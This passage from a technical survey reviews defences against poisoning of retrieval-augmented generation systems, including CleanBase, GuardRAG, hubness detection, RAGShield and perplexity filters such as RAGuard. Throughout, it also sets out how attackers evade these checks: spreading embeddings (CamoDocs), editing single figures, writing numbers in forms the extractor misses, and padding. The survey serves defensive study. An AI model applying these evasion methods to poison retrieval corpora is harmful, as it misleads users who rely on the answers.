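In a large collection, this bound is only useful if p is tiny. With k = 10, 500 poisoned documents and NQ's 2.68 million clean ones, a p of 1 in a million gives a bound of about 1%. At 2 in a million, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Jin and colleagues note that 2.5 standard deviations would put p below 0.01 if similarities were normally distributed, but 0.01 is far too large.

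The proof also treats similarities between documents as independent. In practice, two documents that both resemble a third usually resemble each other, so honest documents form cliques.

For missed attacks, the bound is roughly 1 − r³, where r is the share of pairs of documents planted for the same question whose similarity exceeds τ. r is cubed because a clique of three needs three links. The full formula also allows for other documents crowding the planted ones out of each other's ten nearest. If r is 0.9, the bound is 27%, and if an attacker lowers r to 0.5, it rises to 87.5%. Actual misses should be rarer with five planted documents, since each could belong to any of six cliques of three and the bound is based on only one.

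### What CleanBase caught and what evasion cost

Across nine attacks and six collections, CleanBase flagged 1.9% of clean documents on average. A low rate can still mean many documents, since 1.8% of NQ is about 48,000.

It missed 5.7% of documents from the basic version of PoisonedRAG and 34.2% from the white-box version. On NQ, the figures were 9.6% and 72.6%. The white-box attack optimises each document separately, which makes the documents less alike. DataSentinel, a detector that checks each document separately for injected instructions, missed 98.4% of the basic attack's documents, which contain no instructions.

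On NQ, removing the flagged documents cut the basic attack's success rate from 88% to 12%, but it cut the white-box attack's success rate only from 91% to 73%. Detection also depends heavily on the embedding model. When Jin and colleagues replaced their default model with ANCE, another common retriever, CleanBase missed 92.6% of the basic attack's documents on NQ.

Removing 48,000 clean documents did not change how often the retriever found a correct document for ordinary NQ questions. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the same fact often appearing in several documents. They also wrote questions about clean documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these questions, the share of source documents retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0% on average. Some of those documents were flagged only by the other detectors, so the loss must be greater for the ones CleanBase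 removes.

Two adaptive tests went after the similarity signal directly. In the black-box test, the attacker knew the algorithm but not its settings, and had GPT-4o-mini reword the planted documents to be as different as possible while keeping their meaning. In the white-box test, the attacker knew everything and optimised each document to be close to the question but far from the other planted documents. These are the averages over the six collections:

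| Adaptive test | Success of original attack, no defence | Success of adapted attack, no defence | Success of adapted attack with CleanBase | Poisoned documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 52.7% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| White-box | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |

The attacker lost little by rewording the documents, but CleanBase still caught most of them. The white-box attacker evaded the check almost completely, and its success rate fell by about ten percentage points, to about three quarters of the original rate. Jin and colleagues read these results as evidence of robustness, because evasion weakens the attack. That is fair for the black-box attacker, but the white-box attack was only modestly weakened.

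### Clustering the documents for one question

GuardRAG works later, on the documents retrieved for a single question. It fetches ten documents instead of the usual five, so that there is more legitimate evidence to compare and keep. If two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it drops the lower-ranked one as a near-duplicate.

Next it chooses a clustering threshold for that question. It computes each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the threshold at the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. If the midpoint is above 0.702, GuardRAG skips clustering, because documents that far apart are probably not a planted group. Jiao and colleagues set this cap at 80% of the average distance between clean documents retrieved for the same question, measured on 300 other questions.

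The clustering starts with every document on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, until the average distance between groups exceeds the threshold. Each cluster of at least three documents then gets a suspicion score,

cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1)/(σ + ε),

where q is the question's embedding, μ is the cluster's centre, n is its size and σ is the average distance of its documents from the centre. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster near the question scores highest, and GuardRAG removes the cluster with the top score.

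One of the test questions asked which title a football statistics body gave the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five poisoned documents had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.319 and 0.362, while the other five documents' distances were between 0.611 and 0.951. The largest gap ran from 0.362 to 0.611, so the threshold was 0.486. The poisoned documents formed one cluster, which GuardRAG removed, and the model answered correctly.

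When five of the ten documents were poisoned, the basic attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 23–40% of questions, depending on the dataset. GuardRAG cut this to 0–8%. For the weaker Llama-2-13B, GuardRAG cut the success rate from 77–87% to 2–8%. It removed 95–100% of the poisoned documents and 3–10% of the clean ones.

Most of the benefit comes from the pruning, but the extra documents help too. In a test with three poisoned documents, fetching ten documents without pruning lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 74%. Pruning a set of five lowered it to 8%, but only 60% of answers were correct, presumably because too little evidence remained. Pruning a set of ten lowered it to 3%, and 86% of answers were correct.

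Jiao and colleagues split the poisoned documents into two groups with different content, one of three and one of two. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. It removes only one cluster, so the two groups must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate documents and used feedback from GuardRAG to select five that were less concentrated. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence.

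### One document near many questions

Density can also reveal a single document that lies close to very many questions. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some points, called hubs, are near neighbours of far more points than average. Some hubs arise naturally, but an attacker can also make one so that the same document reaches users who ask about unrelated subjects. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one hub, built from 100 queries, was the top result for over 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

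Their detector, an open-source tool from the networking company Cisco, runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each document appears in the top 20. Higher positions and closer matches count for more. It then converts each document's hit rate h into a robust score,

z = (h − median)/MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the hit rates from their own median. (Some versions also multiply by a constant.)

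We use the median because a hub distorts the average it is compared with. Suppose nine documents appear in 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5% of results, and a hub appears in 40%. The mean is 6.7% and the standard deviation is 11.8%, so the hub's ordinary z-score is only 2.8. The median is 3% and the MAD is 1%, so its robust score is 37.

The detector also measures how evenly a document's hits are spread across topics. It groups the queries into clusters and computes the entropy of the hits across them, scaled from 0 (all hits from one cluster) to 1 (hits spread evenly). A popular travel policy should get its hits from travel questions. Hubs designed to attract every kind of query scored 0.92, and hubs designed for one topic scored 0.06.

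Another signal, stability, is harder to interpret. The detector adds noise to the queries and treats a steady hit count as suspicious. However, Habler and colleagues made hubs by averaging document embeddings, and these hubs lost up to 68% of their hits under noise. The researchers also count this instability as a sign of attack.

In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, nine of the planted hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items.

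Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to find in a scan of the whole collection. Habler and colleagues placed ten of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that attracted all kinds of queries. The harmless hubs filled the top ten places in the detector's ranking, so a reviewer checking ten items would have found no attacks, even though the AUC was 0.995. When the detector used only queries on the targeted topic, it found all ten attacks. The defender therefore has to repeat the scan for each topic worth protecting, using sample queries that resemble real ones.

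They also scanned a million ordinary web passages with no planted documents. Of these passages, 99.9% scored 5.0 or less, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. This gap is encouraging, but the planted hubs came from much smaller collections, so it could be different in a large one. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. Some high-scoring documents are harmless, so in Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content.

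### A single document for a single question

Hub checks miss a poisoned document aimed at one question, because hardly any other queries retrieve it. Group checks miss it too. CleanBase and GuardRAG both ignore groups of fewer than three documents, so they also miss attacks that use two.

Using fewer documents weakens some attacks. On a collection of financial questions, reducing the basic PoisonedRAG attack from five documents to two lowered its success rate from 42% to 29% with no defence in place. CleanBase did not lower it further.

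The CorruptRAG attack needs only one document, and adding more can make it less effective. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it against TrustRAG, a filter that removes tight clusters of retrieved documents and then discards claims that conflict with the model's own knowledge. CorruptRAG succeeded 30.0% of the time with one document but only 8.3% of the time with ten, because the additional documents formed a cluster.

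GuardRAG could help an attack that uses a single poisoned document. It always removes the most suspicious cluster of three or more documents, however low the score. If three legitimate documents are similar enough to form the only cluster, GuardRAG removes them and leaves the poisoned one in place.

### Documents written to differ

Jung and colleagues introduce CamoDocs, an attack that plants several documents but spreads out their embeddings. The documents leave out the question and surround the false claims with harmless text on the same subject, which is altered to make the documents less alike. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded in more than half of attempts against six of the seven defences tested, with each of three open models. Against TrustRAG, the most effective defence, it succeeded in between about a tenth and a third of attempts across three datasets.

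Switching TrustRAG to DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, made it weaker. DBSCAN forms a cluster only where enough documents lie within a fixed radius. It labelled nearly all the retrieved documents as noise, so TrustRAG had no tight cluster to remove.

Jung and colleagues prove that an attacker can't spread documents without limit. For any set of documents with centre c and a question with embedding q,

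average squared distance to q = average squared distance to c + ‖c − q‖².

The last term can't be negative, so the documents' spread around their own centre is at most their average squared distance from the question. Spreading them out further means moving them away from the question, and then they may no longer be retrieved.

The same equation applies to clean documents, which makes detection harder. Five embeddings of length one can each lie 0.6 from the question and still be about 0.9 apart, if they surround it on different sides. Jiao and colleagues found an average distance of 0.877 between clean documents retrieved for the same question, so the limit leaves enough room for poisoned documents to be as spread out as clean ones. PoisonedRAG's documents are much closer together because they all contain the question and make the same claim in similar words, but an attacker can change both.

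The alterations do make CamoDocs documents awkward to read, so a check on the wording might catch some that a density check misses.

### Honest documents that agree

News sites often publish the same agency report with small changes, and companies keep several versions of one policy. If the Lisbon policies for 2024, 2025 and 2026 differ only in the hotel limit, their embeddings are almost identical. CleanBase would probably flag all three, including the current one. GuardRAG would probably treat them as near-duplicates and keep the one the retriever ranked highest, which could be the 2024 version.

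Jiao and colleagues tested this problem without any attack. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG removed the copies before clustering. When they added harmless paraphrases instead, that step didn't remove them, and they were similar enough to form clusters. GuardRAG then removed an average of 3.56 passages per question, and accuracy fell to 72%.

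Legitimate and poisoned documents can also be grouped into the same cluster. For a question about which county the town of Macungie is in, the clustering threshold was 0.697, just under the cap. Five poisoned documents were grouped with four correct ones, and GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it learned in training.

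Tests on well-known facts can hide this kind of damage because the model can answer from memory. Jung and colleagues therefore ran TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, barely above the 3.3% that the model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37.2% of questions from memory, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. Some of the loss on NeoQA may come from TrustRAG's comparison with the model's own knowledge, which doesn't help with invented events. Even so, changing the clustering threshold never brought accuracy above 12.6%.

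A company can avoid some of these mistakes by recording which documents are versions of the same policy and scanning only the current one. It usually has no such record for news reports from the web, so if it finds a dense group of them, checking who published them is better than deleting them just because they are similar.

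## Altered numbers and other small edits that embeddings miss

An attacker with permission to edit an existing document, such as a company's travel policy, can change one figure and leave the subject, the style and nearly every word as they were. Patil (2026) studied this attack on US tax guidance in *RAGShield*. One test passage gave the standard deduction (income that taxpayers can subtract before tax without listing expenses) as $22,500 for a head of household. When the figure was raised to $72,500, the passage's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original's.

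A defender who still has the original can find the changed digit with an ordinary text comparison and doesn't need embeddings. Detection is harder when the defender has only the altered passage and some other documents, because the edit is far smaller than the normal variation among clean documents.

### Why one number barely moves the average

Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and average them:

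e = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n.

Suppose an edit replaces t of the n tokens and changes each of their vectors by at most B. The average moves by the sum of those t changes divided by n. That sum can't be longer than t·B, so

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ (t/n)·B.

If a passage has 200 tokens and an edit changes 2 of them, the embedding moves by at most B/100. If the embedding has length 1 and B = 2, it moves by at most 0.02, and its cosine similarity to the original stays at or above √(1 − 0.02²), or about 0.9998. In a passage of only 20 tokens, the same edit could lower the similarity to about 0.98.

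The bound doesn't depend on how many dollars the edit adds, and the size of the change made almost no difference in Patil's measurements. With the embedding model MiniLM, one minus the cosine similarity averaged 0.0011 both for changes below 1% and for changes above 100%. Patil's explanation is that models treat numbers as separate vocabulary items, so changing "15" to "65" has a fixed effect whatever the arithmetic difference. That is a little too strong, because Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that even older word vectors accurately encode the size of numbers up to 1,000.

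### Two weaknesses in the argument

The proof assumes that only the edited tokens' vectors change. In a modern embedding model, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so changing one number shifts the other vectors too. If each of the 198 unedited vectors in the example moves by just 0.05, together they can move the average by almost another 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 from the edited tokens. A longer document reduces the edited tokens' effect on the average, but not necessarily the effect of these other shifts. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Patil's conclusion that every embedding-based defence must fail on a long enough document. The proof also covers only models that average their token vectors, while BGE, the other model in Patil's tests, normally uses just the first token's vector.

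Patil's headline "sensitivity gap" of 1,459× is also hard to interpret. The paper defines the gap as the change in the number divided by the distance between the embeddings, so the gap would be 100 times larger if the deduction were measured in cents instead of dollars. By that definition, the $50,000 edit alone has a gap of about 2.7 million, which would raise the average over all 174 tested edits above 15,000. The published figure must come from another calculation, probably one based on percentage changes.

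The measurements don't rely on the proof or on this ratio. Patil made 174 edits to 12 passages in the style of government documents. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.9989 with MiniLM and 0.9979 with BGE. A cosine distance (one minus the similarity) threshold of 0.05 caught none of the edits with either model, and a threshold of 0.02 caught one with MiniLM and three with BGE. In 100 edits to real tax documents, the similarity never fell below 0.9974.

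Missing such an edit can be harmful because models often repeat what they retrieve. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) altered passages after retrieval and told a small Llama model to answer only from the retrieved context. Altering one of the three passages made 36% of previously correct answers wrong. With one altered passage, 16% of answers repeated a swapped number and 16% a swapped name, but only 1% repeated an inserted negation. The test used only 37 different questions, and a stronger model might notice more of the contradictions.

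### Numbers and units

Other studies also find that embeddings represent quantities poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number (20% or 5%). The correct answer's embedding was more similar to the question's 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, the models did no better than guessing.

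In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In 19 of them, similarity followed the written digits more closely than the numerical values. In the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. This helps explain the tax example, where $22,500 and $72,500 differ by one digit. The models also matched units unreliably, so "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" could have quite different embeddings.

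Changes of quantity or unit were also among the worst cases in Frias's (2026) audit, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The audited check compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias made 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and the check missed them all because the similarity never fell below 0.832. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

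No other threshold would have worked well either. The AUC for separating these edits from faithful rewrites was below 0.5 for every kind of edit listed here:

| Edit | AUC, first test set | AUC, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

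Embedding checks often rate an honest rewrite as more suspicious than a harmful edit, because the rewrite replaces many words and the edit may replace only one. When Frias compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best embedding models reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Some embeddings can therefore detect a reversal when word overlap is equal, but a defender usually can't control how many words differ in honest text. The samples were small, with ten pairs in each group.

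### Negation, dates and names

Negation is hard to detect in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where adding "not" to a long sentence about research grants leaves the similarity at 0.98. However, *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding models detect negation more reliably than a swapped subject and object, an antonym or a broader term. It tested whether the models scored a translated sentence as closer to its English original than to a slightly altered version. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed, as expected if embeddings average over the whole text.

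The evidence on dates is mixed. *TEMPS* (2026) argues that the models underlying most retrievers never learned temporal distinctions. But Patil found that changing "2025" to "2024" moved the embedding more than changing a dollar amount did. In a test that mixed 12 government-style passages with 1,000 from NQ, an embedding-only check caught 79% of the attacks that substituted an earlier year's values.

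Changing names can have a much larger effect. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced every mention of a person's or country's name in plot summaries of under 250 words. The average similarity between versions with different names ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 embedding models. These figures don't show that a check would catch one altered name in a long contract.

Developers can train embeddings to notice small changes, but this has drawbacks. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to ignore style and notice factual edits. The model still rates texts as highly similar when they share many names but state different relations between them, and it penalises harmless omissions. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) found that teaching embeddings to notice differences such as negation and swapped roles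 made them worse at retrieval on new material.

### Checking the number itself

RAGShield, Patil's system, extracts the numbers from the text and compares them directly. It turns each one into a claim whose main parts are an entity, an attribute, a value and a unit. For example, the sentence "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,000" becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, US dollars).

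Fixed text patterns find the dollar amounts and percentages, and another 120 patterns identify the entities. Many sentences contain a number without the entity it belongs to, such as a worksheet instruction for married couples to enter $12,000. In these cases, RAGShield uses the entity from the nearest earlier sentence that has one. If there is none, it tries the passage as a whole and then the first entity that appears later. This step raised the share of claims with an entity from 87.1% to 98.5%, and a few more patterns raised it to 99.8%. These figures count claims with any entity, whether or not it is the right one.

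The system stores claims in a registry, a database that it searches by entity, attribute and unit. If it finds no exact match, it ignores the attribute, and if that fails too, it looks for values within 15%. It excludes claims from the same source as the new one, then assigns a status based on the rest:

| Other sources in the registry | Status |
|---|---|
| None, or one that agrees | Unverified |
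| One that disagrees | Suspicious |
| Two or more, with over 80% agreeing | Verified |
| Two or more, with some but at most 80% agreeing | Disputed |
| Two or more, with none agreeing | Suspicious |

Suppose an insider adds a document that gives the deduction for single filers as $15,500, while three other sources give $15,000. RAGShield extracts the new claim and finds the three old ones under the same entity, attribute and unit. The agreement rate is 0/3, so RAGShield treats the claim as suspicious. It blocks the passage and gives the model a trusted one with $15,000 instead. The two versions of the passage have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, and $15,500 is a plausible amount, so a range check would probably accept it too.

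RAGShield also checks the timing of changes against a calendar. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, normally announces new amounts in October or November, and they take effect on January 1. If the deduction changes in March, the system flags it. An attacker who makes the change in October avoids this check but still has to get past the registry.

Exact lookup also works well when facts are almost identical. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) built collections of facts with nearly the same wording but different values. Picking the fact with the most similar embedding gave the right one 20% of the time, no better than choosing at random among the similar candidates. Matching the subject and property exactly gave the right one every time.

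### What the 430 attacks tested

Patil split five IRS publications into 2,742 passages and extracted 2,205 claims. For each of 86 claims that appeared in at least two passages, Patil created five attacks, four that added $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 to the amount and one that lowered it by about 3%. RAGShield detected all 430 attacks. An embedding-only check caught 79, and its detection rate was about 18% for each kind of attack. Because the rate hardly varied with the size of the change, the embedding check was probably flagging the same few passages each time, and it might have flagged the unaltered versions too.

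The perfect score applies only to numbers with a second source. The attacks covered 43% of the registry's 199 distinct combinations of entity, attribute and unit. Although Patil's definition of independent sources requires separate publication channels, the second source could also be another section of the same publication, and an insider who can edit one section can often edit the other.

In another test, with three correct sources in the registry and none poisoned, RAGShield detected only 83.3% of attacks. Patil's formula for the minimum detection rate, which assumes that extraction errors are independent, gives 99.5% for three sources, so the formula's assumptions evidently did not hold.

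RAGShield's false positive rate on real government figures is unknown. Patil reports no false positives in 100 clean passages, but these came from NQ and contained no government figures. RAGShield extracted no claims from them, so it had nothing to compare. A useful test would be to run the check on unaltered tax passages and count how many true figures it labels suspicious or disputed.

RAGShield will probably raise some false alarms. On 12 passages with 25 labelled claims, the extractor found all 25 and five extra ones, for a precision of 83.3%. One extra was a combined total of $31,000 for retirement contributions, which could appear to contradict the basic limit of $23,500. When RAGShield ignores the attribute, it may also compare the correct deduction for a married couple with the one for a single person.

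Years cause a similar problem. RAGShield records a claim's year where it can find one, but the registry's search key leaves it out, so the Lisbon hotel limits for 2025 and 2026 would look like a contradiction. Adding the year to the key would help only if the extractor can find the year. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) split financial documents with a method designed to keep table headings with the figures, but 28.9% of the pieces containing numbers still had no fiscal year.

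Attackers can also write a number so that the extractor misses it. Patil tried seven ways of doing this in 139 tests, and the extractor missed the number in 43. All 43 spelled the number out, abbreviated it with a "K" or expressed it as a percentage of last year's amount. Patil argues that these forms are also harder for the answering model to use. That may be true of the percentages, but current models can easily read "$15.5K". Patil's full-system test used only TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

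### When the registry has no right answer

If a number appears in only one document and an insider changes it there, no other source contradicts the change, so RAGShield marks the claim as unverified and lets the passage through. Such numbers may be common in a company, where, for example, only one policy might give the hotel limit for Lisbon. Checking the change against the calendar can still help, but only if the system recorded the old value and the company changes its limits on a fixed schedule.

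The registry may also already contain the wrong value. Detection fell to 45.8% when all three sources were poisoned. When two of the three were poisoned, detection was 87.5%, slightly higher than with none poisoned, because any disagreement can trigger a flag. But in that case the flagged value may be the correct one.

A registry can be wrong without an attacker if it is out of date. In one of the eight questions in his full-system test, Patil uses $18,000 as the correct annual limit on tax-free gifts and $19,000 as the attacker's false value. According to the IRS (2025), the limit "remains at" $19,000 for 2026, so it was also $19,000 in 2025. Patil doesn't state a year for this question, but several other amounts in the test are for 2025. If this one was also meant to be for 2025, RAGShield blocked the correct figure and supplied an old one.

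Genuine changes don't always follow the calendar either. In October 2024, the IRS set the 2025 standard deduction at $15,000 for single filers and $22,500 for heads of household, according to Axios' *IRS releases 2025 tax brackets, inflation adjustments* (2024). A law signed on July 4, 2025, raised these amounts to $15,750 and $23,625 for the same year, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. A registry built before July would have marked the first document with the new figures as suspicious, and so would the calendar check. RAGShield would then have replaced it with a passage containing the old amount. Both old amounts appear as the correct ones in Patil's examples.

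An application could avoid this mistake by sending unexpected changes to a person instead of replacing the passage automatically. The reviewer could check the new amount with the agency that sets it and update the registry. Where official figures are available as structured data, an application can take numbers from that data instead of from retrieved text. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about company finances, uses text retrieval to find what a filing says but takes the numbers from the filing's machine-readable data.

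## Scoring how natural a text reads

Some attacks leave strange text behind, so a detector can check a document's wording without a second source, whereas a registry of numbers helps only when other sources repeat the claim. The usual measure of how natural a text reads is perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well.

### Perplexity, token by token

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), a paper on attacks that make RAG systems refuse to answer, uses the standard formula. In slightly simplified notation, the perplexity of a text with tokens x₁, …, x_t is

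PPL = exp(−(1/t)·[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})]).

If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61, which average 2.30. The phrase's perplexity is e^2.30, or 10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be 32.

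Some papers leave out the exponential and call the average perplexity. Both versions rank texts in the same order, but a threshold of 200 with the exponential is 5.3 without it. The score also depends on the model, so a threshold chosen with one model doesn't carry over to another.

### Short passages in long documents

A strange passage can disappear in the average, as a short instruction does in an embedding. If a share w of the tokens has perplexity P₂ and the rest has P₁, the whole text has

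P₁^(1−w) · P₂^w.

Forty tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 raise the perplexity of a 4,000-token report only from 20 to 20.8. If the defender splits the report into 200-token chunks, the chunk with the gibberish scores 44. A 40-token window that covers the gibberish exactly scores 1,000.

A sliding window avoids splitting a stretch of gibberish between two chunks, but small windows give noisy scores. A single name with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 40-token window from 20 to 26, which adds to the false alarms in long documents.

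An attacker can also dilute the score with padding. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* added clean prose to short poisoned medical passages until they were as long as ordinary ones, and the share that a GPT-2 perplexity threshold missed rose from 6% to 36%. When the words in the padding were shuffled, the threshold missed none, because the padding was now unnatural too.

### From gibberish to fluent documents

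Researchers proposed perplexity filters for language models in 2023, when the best-known automated attacks appended an optimised string to a harmful request. Those strings were gibberish, so the filters caught them easily.

The same filters work on gibberish in retrieved documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studied "blocker" documents, which an algorithm optimises to make the system decline to answer. They had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for clean documents. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, a perplexity threshold of 200 caught at least 99.6% of documents from a PoisonedRAG attack with 30 optimised tokens each. But it caught between 2% and 87% of documents from AdvDecoding, depending on the collection and the retriever. That attack uses a language model to pick tokens that both attract the retriever and read naturally.

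In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on PoisonedRAG documents in three collections, including MS MARCO, a large set of passages for search questions. They focused on the white-box version of the attack.

| Collection | Clean texts flagged, no attack | Clean texts flagged, under attack | Poisoned texts flagged |
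|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 19.7% | 69.7% | 59.3% |
| MS MARCO | 20.5% | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA | 21.7% | 70.4% | 41.3% |

On NQ and HotpotQA, the filter flagged a larger share of clean texts than of poisoned ones, so it did worse than flagging at random. The second column is odd because an attack does not change the perplexity of clean texts, so the threshold or the selection of clean texts must have differed between the two tests.

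A filter caught nearly every white-box document in one study but only 41% in another. One likely reason is that the optimisation started from different text. The GMTP experiments started from 30 blank tokens and replaced them with whatever tokens worked. PoisonedRAG's own code starts from the target question, so some of the question may remain. In both cases, GPT-4 wrote the rest of the document.

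Other attacks also produce poisoned text that scores as more natural than clean text. In the *ADMIT* experiments, perplexity detection had an AUC of 0.23, and it flagged more than 60% of clean passages but fewer than 20% of poisoned ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the poisoned documents were more fluent than clean financial texts, so a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. Flagging low perplexity instead would have removed the most reliable legitimate passages.

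Zou and colleagues had already reported that perplexity could not separate their documents from clean ones, but they say they computed it with cl100k_base, which is a tokeniser. It splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so the formula above can't be applied with it alone. If they used the token frequencies within each text instead, short texts would tend to score low, since a text with 36 different tokens can't score above 36. The poisoned NQ passages have a median of 36 words and the clean ones 81, so the poisoned passages could score lower even if both were equally fluent. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) names the same tokeniser, so its AUCs of 0.53 for text by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text by a Llama model are uncertain for the same reason.

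### Why machine-written text can look more normal

A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, and perplexity measures how probable those tokens are under another language model. The two models are usually trained on similar text.

Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Always picking the likeliest word gives a perplexity of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, while picking words in proportion to their probabilities gives about 2.2. Chat models tend towards the likeliest word, and many applications set them to avoid unlikely ones. People use odd names, local abbreviations and half-finished sentences, which raise perplexity.

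The effect isn't universal. *GraphRAG under Fire* cites earlier work in which machine-written text had higher perplexity than human text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reports that the basic PoisonedRAG passages also tended to score higher than clean ones with GPT-2 as the scoring model (AUC 0.773). But a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents missed 81% of these passages, because many scored only a little above the typical clean document and well below the highest-scoring ones. The direction of the difference therefore depends on who wrote the text, which the defender doesn't know, as well as on the scoring model and the contents of the clean collection.

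### RAGuard: comparing two halves of a text

RAGuard, a defence from Cheng and colleagues, checks for a change in how natural the text reads within a document. The part that attracts the retriever may read differently from the part that misleads the model, even if the document's average score is normal.

For each question, RAGuard retrieves 15 documents instead of five. It splits each document R into two halves and computes the average negative log-probability f of each. It then applies three tests:

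- The perplexity difference, f(first half) − f(second half), must not be unusually high or low.
- The larger of the two values must not be unusually high. This catches documents in which both halves are gibberish and the difference is small.
- The similarity between the document and the question must not be unusually high, because an attacker needs the document to rank well.

Cheng and colleagues remove any document that fails at least one test and give the model the best five that remain. They set the limits using 1,000 randomly chosen texts from the collection, so that 2.5% of those texts score below the lower limit and 2.5% score above the upper limit.

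Suppose the difference in perplexity score between a text's two halves is between −0.9 and 0.8 for 95% of the reference texts, and the higher of the two scores is below 4.5 for 97.5% of them. With these limits, a document whose halves score 5.0 and 3.4 fails both the difference test and the maximum test. A document with scores of 5.2 and 5.1 passes the difference test but fails the maximum test. A fluent but false travel policy with scores of 3.1 and 3.0 passes both, so only the similarity test can still stop it.

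In experiments, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG documents on NQ, 7.6% on MS MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. It flagged 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9% of clean texts, respectively. Used alone, the perplexity tests missed 11–35% of the poisoned documents, and the similarity test missed 31–80%.

Some of these numbers don't fit the published algorithm. Failing any one test is enough to flag a text, so dropping a test can only reduce the number of clean texts flagged. Yet on NQ, the version without the maximum test flagged 40% of clean texts, compared with 2.8% for all three tests. The similarity limit is also puzzling. In a collection of 2.68 million texts, about 67,000 lie above the 97.5th percentile of similarity to a given question, and the top 15 will almost always be among them. As written, the third test would therefore remove almost everything the retriever found. A sensible limit has to be based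 on clean documents that a retriever has already selected, which is how *Ranking Is Not Deciding* set it when re-implementing the method.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of correct answers. The proof assumes that a poisoned document's chance of passing all three tests is at most the product of the three miss rates. If each test misses half of the documents, the product is 12.5%, but if they all miss the same half, the true rate is 50%. That is a real possibility, since two of the tests use the same two perplexity values. The bound is also very weak. If p is the share of poisoned text left after filtering and the model receives k documents, the bound is

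1 − exp(−ck), with c = ⅓(½ − p)²p.

With k = 5, this never exceeds about 3%, whatever p is.

### Rewording and one deleted question

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade RAGuard by rewording the poisoned texts. In one test, GPT-4 paraphrased the texts, and in a second, people rewrote them by hand to resemble clean texts.

| Collection | Original missed | GPT-4 paraphrase missed | Human rewriting missed |
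|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MS MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

Paraphrasing made little difference, and human rewriting made the documents easier to catch. This is a weak test of an adaptive attacker, who would presumably keep the original if the rewritten version was easier to catch. GPT-4 was prompted only to write texts that would lead a model to the wanted answer, and the prompt didn't mention the three scores.

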